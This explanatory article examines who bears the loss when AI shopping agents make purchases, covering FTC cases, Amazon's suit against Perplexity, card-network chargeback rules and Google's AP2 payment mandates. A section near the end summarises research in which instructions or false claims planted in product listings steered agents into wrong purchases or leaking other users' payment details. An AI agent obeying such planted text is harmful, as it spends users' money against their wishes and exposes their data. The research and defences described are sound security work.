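Apple asked parents for a password but, according to the FTC, didn't tell them that entering it opened a 15-minute window in which a child could keep spending. Amazon at first required no password for in-app purchases. Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and Google at least $19 million. Amazon fought its case, and in 2016 a federal judge ruled that it had billed customers without their express, informed consent. In 2022 the FTC reached a $245 million settlement with Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite.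 Players could be charged for pressing a single button, sometimes while trying to wake the game from sleep mode.

These cases closely resemble the egg order. Each company had the customer's payment details and let a purchase go through without checking that the account holder wanted it. Giving Apple a password for one purchase wasn't consent to others, and giving an agent a grocery login to compare prices arguably isn't consent to an order.

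Apple, Google and Amazon, however, billed the customers themselves and kept a share of the money, while an agent's developer may receive nothing from the sale. A user who knowingly turned off confirmation has also given a kind of express consent in advance. An FTC case doesn't give an individual user a right to sue, though state consumer laws often do, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision narrowed the FTC's ability to win refunds. The cases are most useful against a developer whose agent repeatedly buys without asking, and offer little guidance when an agent asks and then gets the size wrong.

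### Whether a user's permission opens the shop door

An agent needs access to a store before it can buy anything there, and the seller may refuse it. Amazon told Perplexity that its agents weren't allowed to use the Amazon store. Perplexity nevertheless released Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that shops on Amazon through the user's account. The assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent, which made it harder to block.

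Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. The court accepted that users had given permission but held that Perplexity also needed Amazon's permission.

The Ninth Circuit vacated that order on August 4, focusing on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so on the evidence before the court, the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. The judges added that Amazon's reading of the law might expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

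The law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), warns that agents face more risk if they don't go through the user's computer. Meta's Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, so it presumably runs at least partly on Meta's servers. The Ninth Circuit's ruling may therefore protect Meta less than Perplexity.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider a ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

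The ruling doesn't give agents a right to enter. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has since turned to contract law. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, it had begun blocking Muse, with a notice telling customers that access by an unauthorized agent violates the conditions they agreed to.

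Those conditions are a contract with the customer. If an agent gets past the block and Amazon ships the order, the sale is probably still valid, but the customer may have broken Amazon's terms by using the agent. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the amended complaint.

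## Chargebacks and card network rules for agent purchases

A user who can't settle a dispute with a shop over a $110 pair of shoes is more likely to complain to the card issuer than to go to court. The issuer may be able to recover the money through a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment under the card network's rules. It has to match the complaint to one of the network's listed reasons, but it doesn't have to decide whether the sale was binding. The networks wrote those reasons for purchases made by people.

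A chargeback lets a card issuer take money back from the merchant's side under network rules, which are contracts that bind the banks and, through the acquirer, the merchant. It isn't a legal right of the cardholder. Statutes determine what the issuer owes its customer, and those obligations don't always match the issuer's chargeback rights. Regulation E gives a debit card user no remedy for shoes that differ from the shop's description, but the issuer may still be able to recover the money through a chargeback. An issuer may also owe a customer a refund by law and have no chargeback that covers it, in which case the issuer bears the loss.

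### From complaint to final decision

Visa cardholders usually have 120 days to dispute a charge, with an outer limit of 540 days, according to *Visa Chargeback Dispute Rules, Fees & Time Limits* (2025) by Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants. US law gives cardholders only 60 days after the statement to report a billing error, so a user who misses that deadline loses the legal right to a correction but may still get a chargeback.

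According to Visa's 2024 guide for merchants, the issuer may ask the cardholder to explain the problem in detail, then checks whether the rules let it dispute the payment. If they do, it sends the payment back to the acquirer, which takes the amount out of the merchant's account if the dispute is valid. The issuer often gives the cardholder a provisional credit in the meantime, and sometimes the law requires one.

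The merchant can accept the loss or contest it with evidence, such as proof of delivery. By then, its payment processor may already have taken the disputed amount. Adyen, for example, withdraws it once the dispute begins. A merchant that loses the dispute has usually lost the goods as well as the money. If the merchant's account is empty, the acquirer (the merchant's bank) has to pay.

If the issuer rejects the merchant's evidence, Mastercard's rules give it 45 days to file for pre-arbitration, according to Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Process*. The merchant can then accept the chargeback, paying the disputed amount and an extra fee, or refuse. If it refuses, the issuer has 10 days to drop the case or ask Mastercard for a final ruling through arbitration, and the loser pays $500 in fees. For fraud claims, the issuer can skip pre-arbitration and go straight to arbitration, according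 to ChargebackStop. Neither side has much reason to risk $500 over $110 shoes, so many small disputes probably end when one side gives up.

### The reasons an issuer can give

Visa sorts disputes into four groups with numbered conditions. Mastercard also has four groups, which Valitor, an acquirer, lists with their codes. These are the reasons that matter most for online shopping:

| The cardholder's complaint | Visa condition | Mastercard code | Evidence that helps the merchant |
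|---|---|---|---|
| "I didn't permit this payment" | 10.4, fraud | 4837 | Data linking the cardholder to the order |
| "Nothing arrived" | 13.1, not received | 4853 | Proof of delivery |
| "This isn't what the shop described" | 13.3, not as described or defective | 4853 | The product page and the order |
| "I cancelled it" | 13.7, cancelled merchandise | 4853 | The cancellation terms the buyer accepted |
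| "The shop charged the wrong amount" | 12.5, incorrect amount | 4834 | The total shown at checkout |

The remaining group on each network concerns issuer approval, for example when a merchant completes a sale after the issuer has declined it.

The fraud code accounted for 41% of Mastercard chargebacks in 2024, according to Elavon's *Mastercard transactions Chargeback reason codes*. It also covers charges that cardholders don't recognize, because Mastercard no longer has a separate code for them, according to Redo's *The Mastercard chargeback reason codes a Shopify store actually sees*. An agent that searches the whole web will often buy from shops its user has never heard of. Some users will see an unfamiliar name on their statement and report fraud in good faith.

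### "My agent misunderstood me"

If a user asks for size 9 and the agent orders size 8, none of these chargeback reasons applies. The user gave the agent the card, the shop described the shoes correctly and sent what was ordered, and the amount was right. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* gives a similar example, in which an agent allowed to spend up to $500 at travel merchants books the wrong flight. The account is valid and the purchase is within the spending limit, so neither the bank's records nor the merchant's show a problem.

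In one way, this is an ordinary mistake. A person who orders size 8 by accident can't claim a chargeback, because the merchant did nothing wrong, and has to rely on the shop's return policy. If the agent is just the user's tool, its mistake should be treated the same way.

To a merchant, a genuine dispute over an agent's purchase can look just like a false claim. The card industry uses the term "friendly fraud" when a cardholder disputes a purchase they actually made. A merchant that gets a fraud dispute over correctly delivered shoes can't easily tell whether the agent made a mistake, the user forgot giving the instruction, or the user is trying to get the shoes for free.

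The rules also give users an incentive to report an agent's mistake as a purchase they never approved. A user who truthfully reports that the agent picked the wrong size has a weak case, while one who says "I never approved this" may get the money back. The second statement isn't necessarily a lie, since the user never approved size 8. Goodwin expects large merchants to pass this risk to agent companies by contract, but small shops may lack the bargaining power to do so.

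Agent purchases also weaken the evidence merchants usually use to dispute chargebacks. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) compares what a merchant can collect from a human customer and from an agent. With an agent, the IP address may belong to the agent company's servers, the device data may be missing, and there may be no browsing history that shows someone comparing products. One of Visa's main defences against fraud claims lets a merchant match details such as the IP address and device to earlier purchases that the cardholder didn't dispute. A match is weak evidence of who the customer is if every order comes from the same data centre, and a merchant missing these details may have nothing to match.

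### 3-D Secure when no cardholder is there

3-D Secure is the card industry's system for verifying a cardholder's identity during an online purchase. The merchant sends the issuer data about the device and the order. If the data look normal, the issuer accepts them without asking the customer to do anything. Otherwise it sends the customer a challenge, such as a texted code or a fingerprint request.

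This check also changes who pays for fraud. Normally the merchant bears the loss when a thief uses someone's card online. Under Visa's version, Visa Secure, a merchant whose customer passes the check is protected from certain fraud disputes. The issuer bears those losses instead, on the reasoning that it had a chance to examine the customer and approved. The shift doesn't affect disputes about the goods themselves, such as a complaint about shoe size.

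FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes how an agent tends to fail the issuer's authentication check. The issuer's system may examine up to 150 pieces of data, and an agent running on a server has a data centre's IP address and no typing rhythm. The system therefore asks for further proof of identity, but the agent can't provide a fingerprint or receive a text message, and the purchase times out. A merchant that takes the payment without the check keeps the fraud risk, if the issuer approves the payment at all.

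In a human-present purchase, the user can answer the 3-D Secure challenge. For human-not-present purchases, 3-D Secure lets a merchant or payment platform start a check without the cardholder, but that check must link to an earlier one that the cardholder passed. This works for a shop the user has bought from before, but works badly for one the agent has just found.

Card networks verify the user when the user sets up the agent or approves an instruction, and then give the agent a payment token. Chargeflow writes that the issuer "typically" carries the fraud risk when an agent pays with an authenticated token through a network's program. A signature that identifies the agent doesn't by itself shift the loss to the issuer.

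### What Visa and Mastercard have published

Visa has gone furthest in its rulebook. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, date its framework for agent payments to April 18, 2026. According to Chargeflow, the edition of October 24 requires a registered agent provider to:

- check the cardholder's identity and get consent before it stores a card or acts on instructions, which must have an expiry date;
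- buy only within the criteria the cardholder set, using the token issued for the purpose;
- pass the cardholder's details to the merchant;
- keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days after processing.

The retention period in the last requirement looks a little short. Cardholders usually have about 120 days to dispute a charge, so the confirmation could be gone before the merchant has to respond. Even if the merchant still has it, the confirmation records what the agent bought, while a dispute about a misunderstanding depends on what the user asked for.

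The same rules make the cardholder responsible for anything the registered provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. This is the closest any card network has come to ruling on cases where an agent misunderstood the user, and it goes against the user. It also fits poorly with the provider's duty to stay within the cardholder's criteria because, read literally, it makes the cardholder responsible even for purchases that the rules forbid the provider to make. Visa hasn't explained how an issuer should apply this in a given case, and it added no dispute procedure for agents.

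Network rules can't remove statutory rights. This rule changes little for American users, who probably bear the loss anyway when an agent overspends. An issuer in the European Union may still owe the user a refund, and if the rule also stops the issuer from charging the purchase back to the merchant, the issuer bears the loss.

Visa also runs the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants verify agents and avoid malicious bots. It launched the protocol with the internet company Cloudflare in October 2025. An agent signs its requests, and the merchant can keep the signed record in case of a dispute. Visa has not published how much that record counts as evidence. Its paper *Designing for autonomous payments* (2026) lists liability allocation among the things that still have to evolve.

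FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents in April 2026. Mastercard deals with them through a program called Agent Pay, which registers agents and gives each one its own tokens. In a dispute, Mastercard expects all parties to rely on the signed records in Verifiable Intent, the framework it released with Google in March. Mastercard doesn't appear to have published any change in who pays. Eco, a payments company, writes that the issuer bears fraud losses on Agent Pay tokens as it does on others, which is plausible but isn't Mastercard's own statement.

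Neither network makes the agent's developer pay for a chargeback. The shop remains the seller, and under the terms of ChatGPT Wallet, as reported by Chargeflow, OpenAI may share its records of a purchase but won't decide or fund chargebacks unless the law requires it. Worldpay processes card payments for merchants, and its *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* calls the division of losses between merchant, issuer and agent platform "largely unresolved" for anything beyond straightforward fraud.

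### EMVCo's draft

EMVCo, which manages the specifications for 3-D Secure and payment tokens, is working on a standard that several networks could share. EMVCo (2026) released a draft framework on September 1 and took comments until the end of the month. The draft proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where banks and merchants could register, look up and update what a consumer has allowed an agent to do.

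A shared record is mainly useful for standing permissions. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. A fourth purchase might exceed the limit even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. With a shared record, the issuer could see how much of the $300 was left.

EMVCo may later define a standard marker in the payment message to show that an agent was involved, and a way to identify the agent. For now, adoption is voluntary, and Chargeflow notes that the draft doesn't address disputes or liability. Better records would settle more arguments about what the user asked for, but someone would still have to decide who pays when the records show that the agent got it wrong.

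### American Express's cover for agent errors

American Express has made that decision, at least on paper. In April 2026 it announced Agent Purchase Protection, which is to cover cardholders when a registered agent makes a mistake. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the terms:

- The card must be a US credit card issued by one of two American Express companies.
- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit.
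- The agent must have sent American Express the purchase intent, meaning a record of what the cardholder wanted, which the cardholder has authenticated.
- The purchase must depart from that intent.
- The cardholder must first start a return with the merchant, where a return is possible.

The protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error. The published terms set no dollar cap. They let American Express refuse claims that are fraudulent or where the intent is subjective or impossible to verify, and give "best" and "really nice" as examples of such intent. The company can change the terms at any time or limit agent purchases.

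The cover would suit a user who asked for size 9 and got size 8. It might only partly suit one who asked for the best laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old, because a $600 laptop clearly breaks the instruction but a bad one for $450 may not. A claim for Fowler's eggs would also be difficult, since there may have been no authenticated purchase intent for the order to depart from.

If the user approves a final basket containing size 8 in a human-present purchase, American Express could treat that basket as the user's intent, which would mean the agent made no error. The terms don't specify which record counts when the original request and the approved basket differ.

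American Express can make this promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it runs the network and issues many of its own cards, so it doesn't need thousands of banks to agree. It hasn't said whether it will absorb the cost or recover some of it from merchants. It said the cover would come "in the future", with a list of registered agents and full terms to follow. In November, Chargeflow was still relying on the announcement.

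### The four shoe purchases as disputes

During a dispute, the user bears the loss first, then the issuer once it gives the user a provisional credit, then the merchant when the chargeback goes through. If the merchant's evidence succeeds, the merchant gets the money back and the issuer bears the loss again. The issuer can then pass the loss back to the user by withdrawing the credit, unless the law forbids that.

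The table shows who probably bears the loss if the user tells the truth and doesn't return the shoes. "Saved card" means the agent entered a stored card number and nobody passed a 3-D Secure check. "Registered agent" means a payment with an authenticated Visa token under the October rules. No published decision confirms any of these answers.

| Case | Closest reason | Final loss, saved card | Final loss, registered agent |
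|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong size, $110 | Not as described | User | User |
| B: $165, over the limit | Fraud | Merchant if the issuer accepts the claim, otherwise user | User or issuer |
| C: $110 after the user told only the agent to stop | Fraud | Merchant if the issuer accepts the claim, otherwise user | User or issuer |
| C: $110 after the user told the issuer too | Fraud | Merchant | Issuer |
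| D: $118, false product description | Not as described | Merchant | Merchant |
| D: $118, text planted by a stranger | Fraud | Merchant if the issuer accepts the claim, otherwise user | User or issuer |

In case A, the merchant should win by showing that the shoes match the product page and the order. A merchant with little evidence or time may still lose, but the user would do better to return the shoes. If the merchant accepts the return and then doesn't issue the refund, the user has a much stronger dispute, because Visa has a separate dispute condition for missing credits.

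In Case B, the shop charged what its checkout displayed, so the amount wasn't incorrect. The user has to argue that a payment above the limit was made without permission. With a saved card, the merchant could then lose both the $165 and the shoes because of a limit it couldn't see. With a registered agent, the merchant is much safer, and the dispute is between the user and the issuer. Where the table lists "User or issuer", which of them bears the loss depends mostly on the country's payment law.

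Visa's condition for cancelled recurring payments doesn't help much in case C, since a one-off purchase isn't a subscription. The outcome depends on whether the cardholder told the issuer, as it does under American law.

If the seller lied in case D, it should lose the dispute under either route, and its acquirer pays if the seller has disappeared. If a third party planted the text, the saved-card result is hard to defend, because an honest seller may have to pay for an attack on someone else's software.

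Under American Express's published terms, its protection would pay for A and B, including the whole $165. It may not pay for D, because the agent bought what the user asked for and stayed within the limit. Coverage of C depends on whether withdrawing permission also cancels the recorded intent.

Card network rules don't apply if the agent pays in stablecoins through x402. FBT Gibbons points out that the protocol has no chargeback mechanism, so the user would have to ask the seller for a refund.

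### How many disputes there are

Chargeflow, which would have commercial reasons to quote a dispute rate for agent purchases, says no public source gives one. The card networks publish only totals. Visa (2026) counted 106 million disputes of all kinds in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. Agents can't have caused much of that rise, since Fortune (2026) described their use for purchases as relatively limited in April 2026.

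Merchants have a reason to worry about even a modest rate. Visa can act against a merchant whose monthly fraud reports and disputes number at least 1,500 and reach 1.5% of its online Visa sales, a threshold that applies in the United States and the European Union among other places. Ignoring the details of how Visa counts, let *s* be the share of orders that come from agents, *d* the dispute rate on those orders and *b* the rate on the rest. The merchant's overall rate is

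*sd* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

Chargeflow gives a hypothetical example in which 0.6% of non-agent orders (*b*) and 6% of agent orders (*d*) lead to disputes. A shop that gets a tenth of its orders from agents then has an overall dispute rate of 1.14%. The rate reaches 1.5% when agents place about one order in six. If *d* were 3%, the rate would reach 1.5% when agents placed three orders in eight. A merchant can't measure *d* without knowing which orders came from agents.

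## Payment protocols that record what the user approved

Many disputes over an agent's purchase depend on what the user allowed, which an ordinary card payment doesn't record. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is intended to record it, mainly through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user allowed an agent to buy or pay. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if someone has changed the record.

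Google published version 0.1 of its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026). The first version had an intent mandate for the user's goal, a cart mandate for the chosen goods and a payment mandate for the money. Many pages, including research papers from the second half of 2026, still describe those three. Version 0.2 has two types, the Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate, and each can be open or closed.

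The new version also changed what the user signs. An intent mandate held a goal in ordinary language, such as "buy Nike Pegasus 41 men's size 10" (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*). An open mandate instead holds conditions that simple software can check.

### What the two mandates contain

A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and with which card. AP2 separates them partly for privacy, according to its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The merchant receives the Checkout Mandate, while the Payment Mandate goes to the wallet, the card network and the merchant's payment processor.

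A closed mandate covers one specific purchase. The merchant signs the checkout, which lists the goods and the total and can include the shipping and return policies. Software then computes a hash of the checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Both closed mandates contain this hash, so someone who stole the Payment Mandate couldn't use it to pay for a different checkout.

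An open mandate contains conditions that the user sets in advance and the agent's public key, so that only that agent can use it. Version 0.2 defines two conditions for a Checkout Mandate, which are a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable products with quantities. It defines eight for a Payment Mandate, including a range for the amount, allowed payees, allowed cards and a period in which the payment may take place. One of the eight is a total budget for repeated purchases, which works only if someone keeps a running total. Companies can define further conditions, but a company that receives one it doesn't recognize must treat it as failed.

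### Who approves and who checks

The agent drafts the mandates and the user approves them on what AP2 calls a trusted surface. This could be a screen in a wallet app, a browser or the agent developer's own app, as long as it is controlled by ordinary code rather than a language model. AP2 assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker, so it doesn't rely on the agent to describe the purchase honestly.

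After the user approves, the trusted screen can sign with a credential that belongs to the user, such as a digital version of a payment card on their phone. Alternatively, the agent's developer can sign with its own key, but this signature shows only that the developer vouches for the user's approval. AP2's worked example of a human-not-present purchase uses a developer's key.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the checking between several companies:

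| Who checks | What it receives | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Checkout Mandate | That the purchase matches the merchant's own latest checkout and any conditions on goods and shops |
| Credential provider (often the user's wallet) and sometimes the card network | Payment Mandate | The amount, payee and other payment conditions, before releasing a payment token |
| Merchant's payment processor | Payment token | That the token is for this checkout |

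Ordinary code has to make these checks even if the merchant or wallet also uses AI agents. One company can play several of these roles.

The merchant and its payment processor then each sign a receipt. Each receipt records whether the purchase succeeded, the time, the hash of the corresponding closed mandate, and an order or payment number. If a check fails, the receipt contains an error code instead.

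### Buying the shoes with the user present

Suppose the agent has found size 9 running shoes for $110 and the user is available to approve them.

1. The shop signs a checkout for one pair at $110.
2. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate, and sends both to the trusted screen.
3. The user sees the shoes, the shop, the total and the card, and approves with a fingerprint. The screen signs both mandates.
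4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with its checkout and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks the token. The processor and the shop send back their receipts.

These records don't need to include the user's $120 limit, because the user approved $110 directly. According to AP2's documentation, an ordinary online checkout could often replace this process.

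### Buying the shoes while the user is away

Now suppose that on Monday no suitable pair costs less than $120. The agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy, and the user approves two open mandates. On Thursday the price of one pair drops to $112, and the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. The main fields might look like this:

| Field | Open mandate, Monday | Closed mandate, Thursday |
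|---|---|---|
| Goods | One pair from a list of size 9 products | The shop's signed checkout for one of those pairs |
| Shop | Any of three named shops | The shop with the $112 pair |
| Amount | At most 12,000 US cents | 11,200 US cents |
| Card | The user's Visa card | The same card |
| Link between the two types | The Payment Mandate contains a hash of the open Checkout Mandate | Both contain the hash of the shop's checkout |
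| Agent's key | The public key of the only agent allowed to use the mandate | The agent's signature |
| Expiry | The following Monday | Optional |

The wallet and the shop receive both the open and the closed mandate, so each can compare the purchase with the conditions it has to check. If the shop can't tell whether the purchase meets those conditions, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final checkout.

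The list of goods is hard to write when the user wants a type of product rather than a specific item. In AP2's own example, the user allows the purchase of one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers in women's size 9, for at most $200, within an hour. The size is part of the product's identifier, so a merchant can check it by comparing two strings of text. But the user in the running-shoe example asked for any running shoes in size 9, which neither of the standard checkout conditions can express. The agent could search first and list every acceptable product, but the list would exclude any suitable pair that a shop added later. If the agent left out the list, the mandate would not prevent it from buying size 8 or a product other than shoes.

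Under contract law, a shop that knows about a buyer's limit has a weaker claim to payment above it. AP2 puts the $120 ceiling in the Payment Mandate, which the shop doesn't check unless it acts as its own payment processor. This keeps the shop from learning how much the user was willing to pay, but it also lets the shop argue that it didn't know of any limit.

AP2's documentation is inconsistent about how to write amounts. The definition of the amount range calls for whole cents, and the sneaker example gives $200 as 20000. But the short example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50. If one company writes a $120 limit as 12000 and another reads that number as dollars, the limit becomes $12,000.

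### Other protocols

Several other protocols cover parts of the same purchase. They differ mainly in what they prove.

| Protocol | What it can show | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The purchase or conditions that the user approved | Goods, shops, amounts, cards and dates |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | The checkout that the agent completed | The payment token's merchant, maximum amount and lifetime |
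| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | Which agent contacted the shop | Nothing about the goods or the price |
| Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent (Mastercard) | A registered agent, and a link between the instruction and the result | Which agent can use the token |
| x402 | That a wallet's key signed a stablecoin payment | The amount and recipient of that payment |

The Agentic Commerce Protocol mostly standardizes how agents and shops handle checkouts. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) describes its operations, which let an agent create, retrieve, update, complete or cancel a checkout session. The shop remains the seller and uses a delegated payment token to charge the user without giving the agent the card number.

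Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies the agent but doesn't show what the user asked for. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2. Louck and colleagues describe it as proof produced after the fact, which can help resolve a dispute but can't prevent the purchase. With x402, the payment itself is the main record unless an accompanying AP2 mandate records the permission.

Most of these protocols are available, but it's unclear how many consumer purchases each one handles. AP2 seems furthest from everyday use. In 2026, Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because they could find no complete public deployment. Google's sample agents use mock payment companies, and its existing "agentic checkout" feature, which buys from a store's website at the user's direction, is a separate product. Google has handed further work on the AP2 specification to the FIDO Alliance, an industry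 body best known for its passwordless sign-in standards.

OpenAI and Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 for purchases inside ChatGPT. ChatGPT Wallet has since launched with tokens that work like ordinary card numbers, so a shop no longer needs the protocol to sell to ChatGPT users. Visa's and Mastercard's agent programs have an early advantage because shops already take their cards. People can already pay for online services with x402, but few ordinary shops have a reason to accept it.

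No single protocol seems likely to become the standard. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) advises merchants not to wait for one. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reported in September 2026 on an effort to make the existing protocols work together. A few weeks later, Meta and the software company Sierra announced another open standard, for how personal agents deal with businesses. Their partners include Shopify, Stripe and Walmart (PYMNTS, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026).

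### What a valid signature doesn't show

A valid signature shows that someone with the right key approved a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the user understood it. Someone buying shoes may give a screen of conditions as little attention as they give a website's terms, and can easily miss a $200 maximum when they expect to pay $110.

The signature also doesn't show that the agent chose well. If the mandate allows 12 products, buying any of them is valid, including the one with the worst reviews. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* says that neither AP2 nor the Agentic Commerce Protocol specifies whether the delivered product has to match the description, or what information a person needs before approving a purchase.

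AP2's designers accept that an agent may make a poor choice, but they say the conditions limit how much harm it can do. A hijacked agent with a saved card number could spend thousands of dollars, while one with the mandate in the running-shoe example could spend no more than $120, and only at three known shops. This protection depends on which conditions are set. Louck and colleagues found that Google's sample agent for human-present purchases includes no conditions at all, and that an empty list passes every check. This matters less when the user approves the final basket, but developers often start from sample code and could copy the omission into agents that buy without that approval.

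### What security researchers found

Researchers published at least five analyses of AP2 in 2026 and found several kinds of weaknesses. The most basic is that a seller can influence the agent before anyone signs anything.

In an early test, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (*Whispers of Wealth*, 2026) built a shopping agent on version 0.1 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When a product description contained planted instructions, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six the choice clearly conflicted with the request. Without the instructions, this never happened in ten trials. In another ten, a malicious user tried to get the agent to reveal other customers' data and succeeded twice. The mandates remained valid throughout. Ten trials of one request with one model are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that the signatures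 don't prevent this kind of attack.

Louck and colleagues ran many more tests and examined planted commands separately from planted factual claims. On the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use, one attack with planted commands led the agent to fetch another user's payment details in 90% of tests. In 56% of tests, a second led it to assemble a basket that differed from the one the user had seen. A third attack used only a single factual claim in a product listing, for example about stock, and moved the agent from a cheaper product to a more expensive one in 73.3% of tests.

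The planted fact is harder to defend against, because a model trained to ignore instructions in web pages still has to read the facts. It worked to some extent on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tested. It worked only 1.2% of the time on one model from another company, which suggests that training can help. But users can't easily tell which kind of model is shopping for them.

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which checks that each request for payment details belongs to the current user's session and that each item in the basket matches its listing. In their tests, these checks blocked the first two attacks without blocking any honest purchases. These checks can't block the third, because the shop did offer the expensive product at that price, so A-VIP asks the user to confirm spending that the mandate didn't clearly allow. If the user has stated a budget,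 honest purchases within that budget don't need this confirmation.

An attacker or a faulty program might also use a valid mandate twice or for the wrong purchase. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study done at eBay, simulated such attempts. A system that checked only signatures and expiry dates caught none of them. A system that also accepted each mandate only once, and only for the intended task and merchant, caught them all, taking about 3.8 milliseconds per check at 10,000 transactions a second.

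The paper predates version 0.2, which ties mandates more closely to a purchase and adds defences against reuse. Under the new version, the ordinary code in the shopping agent must still avoid signing two purchases under one single-use permission. Wallets and networks "may" reject duplicates but are not required to. If the agent's code fails and no wallet or network rejects the duplicate, a user who approved one pair of shoes could get two.

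Some flaws have nothing to do with language models, so a better model wouldn't fix them. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reports 33 of these across three platforms. Their causes include taking a payment address from an untrusted source, exposing passwords in logs, and checking who is calling but not what the caller is allowed to do. Louck built a separate layer of checks between agents and services. In the traffic that passed through it, the layer stopped four of the five types of flaw and only gave a warning about the fifth. Fourteen of the 33 flaws are in Google's reference code for AP2 version 0.2. Most of these findings come from examining the code, and only one involved a live attack from start to finish. They are good evidence about the reference code but weaker evidence about products that companies might build from the specification.

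In the broadest analysis, Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to version 0.2 in five groups: misleading the agent, impersonating someone with authority, corrupting the software or services that agents depend on, confusing the state of a transaction, and leaving gaps in the evidence. They scored each threat by averaging a standard severity rating with a rating for risks specific to agents, and eight threats scored high in at least one type of system. Eight other experts used the same method on a sample of the threats and agreed with the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. This agreement suggests that the scores are consistent, but it can't show how often such attacks will happen.

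In one of their demonstrations, a person who wants a camera for at most $50 approves a mandate that allows $80 and names no shop. The user sees the higher figure and accepts the seller's explanation for it, without anyone forging a signature or hiding a field. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted screen display the exact maximum, state plainly when the mandate doesn't restrict the shop, and refuse to sign a maximum above the user's own limit. Refusing to sign would have prevented the overcharge, but the screen can do this only if it gets the user's original limit from a source other than the agent.

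### Mandates as evidence in the four shoe purchases

In a dispute, AP2 lets an investigator use hashes to link the Checkout Mandate, the Payment Mandate and the two receipts. These records show what the user or the agent signed, what the shop offered and whether each company accepted it. The table assumes that the user approved open mandates and left before the purchase.

| Case | What should happen | What the record shows if the purchase goes through |
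|---|---|---|
| A: wrong size, $110 | The shop refuses if the mandate lists only size 9 products | The shop's mistake, if the list excluded size 8; otherwise a permitted purchase |
| B: $165 | The wallet refuses, because the maximum is $120 | The wallet's mistake |
| C: $110 after the user withdrew permission | The purchase fails only if the mandate has expired or the agent has deleted it | A permitted purchase |
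| D: $118, misleading page | Nothing stops it | A permitted purchase |

Mandates, which are signed records of what the user approved, help most in disputes over what an agent was allowed to spend. With a saved card, the user has no such record and has to argue the point. A card issuer could also use the mandate to recover the money from whoever failed to check the purchase against it.

In A, the outcome depends on how the agent wrote the list. An agent that misread the request could put size 8 products in the open mandate, and a user who didn't notice the mistake would sign for the wrong size. The same problem can occur in a human-present purchase, where the user would approve a final checkout for size 8.

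AP2 does little for the user in C. It recommends short expiry periods and letting users manage active mandates in the agent, but its checking rules don't require the shop or wallet to find out whether the user has changed their mind. A one-hour mandate would have expired by the next day, but a week-long one would not. The user would need separate evidence that they had withdrawn approval, such as a message to the issuer.

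The record for D is accurate but incomplete. The merchant's signed checkout lists the shoes and the price, but it doesn't have to include the description or planted text that influenced the agent. A user will need the agent's own log to prove what the page contained.

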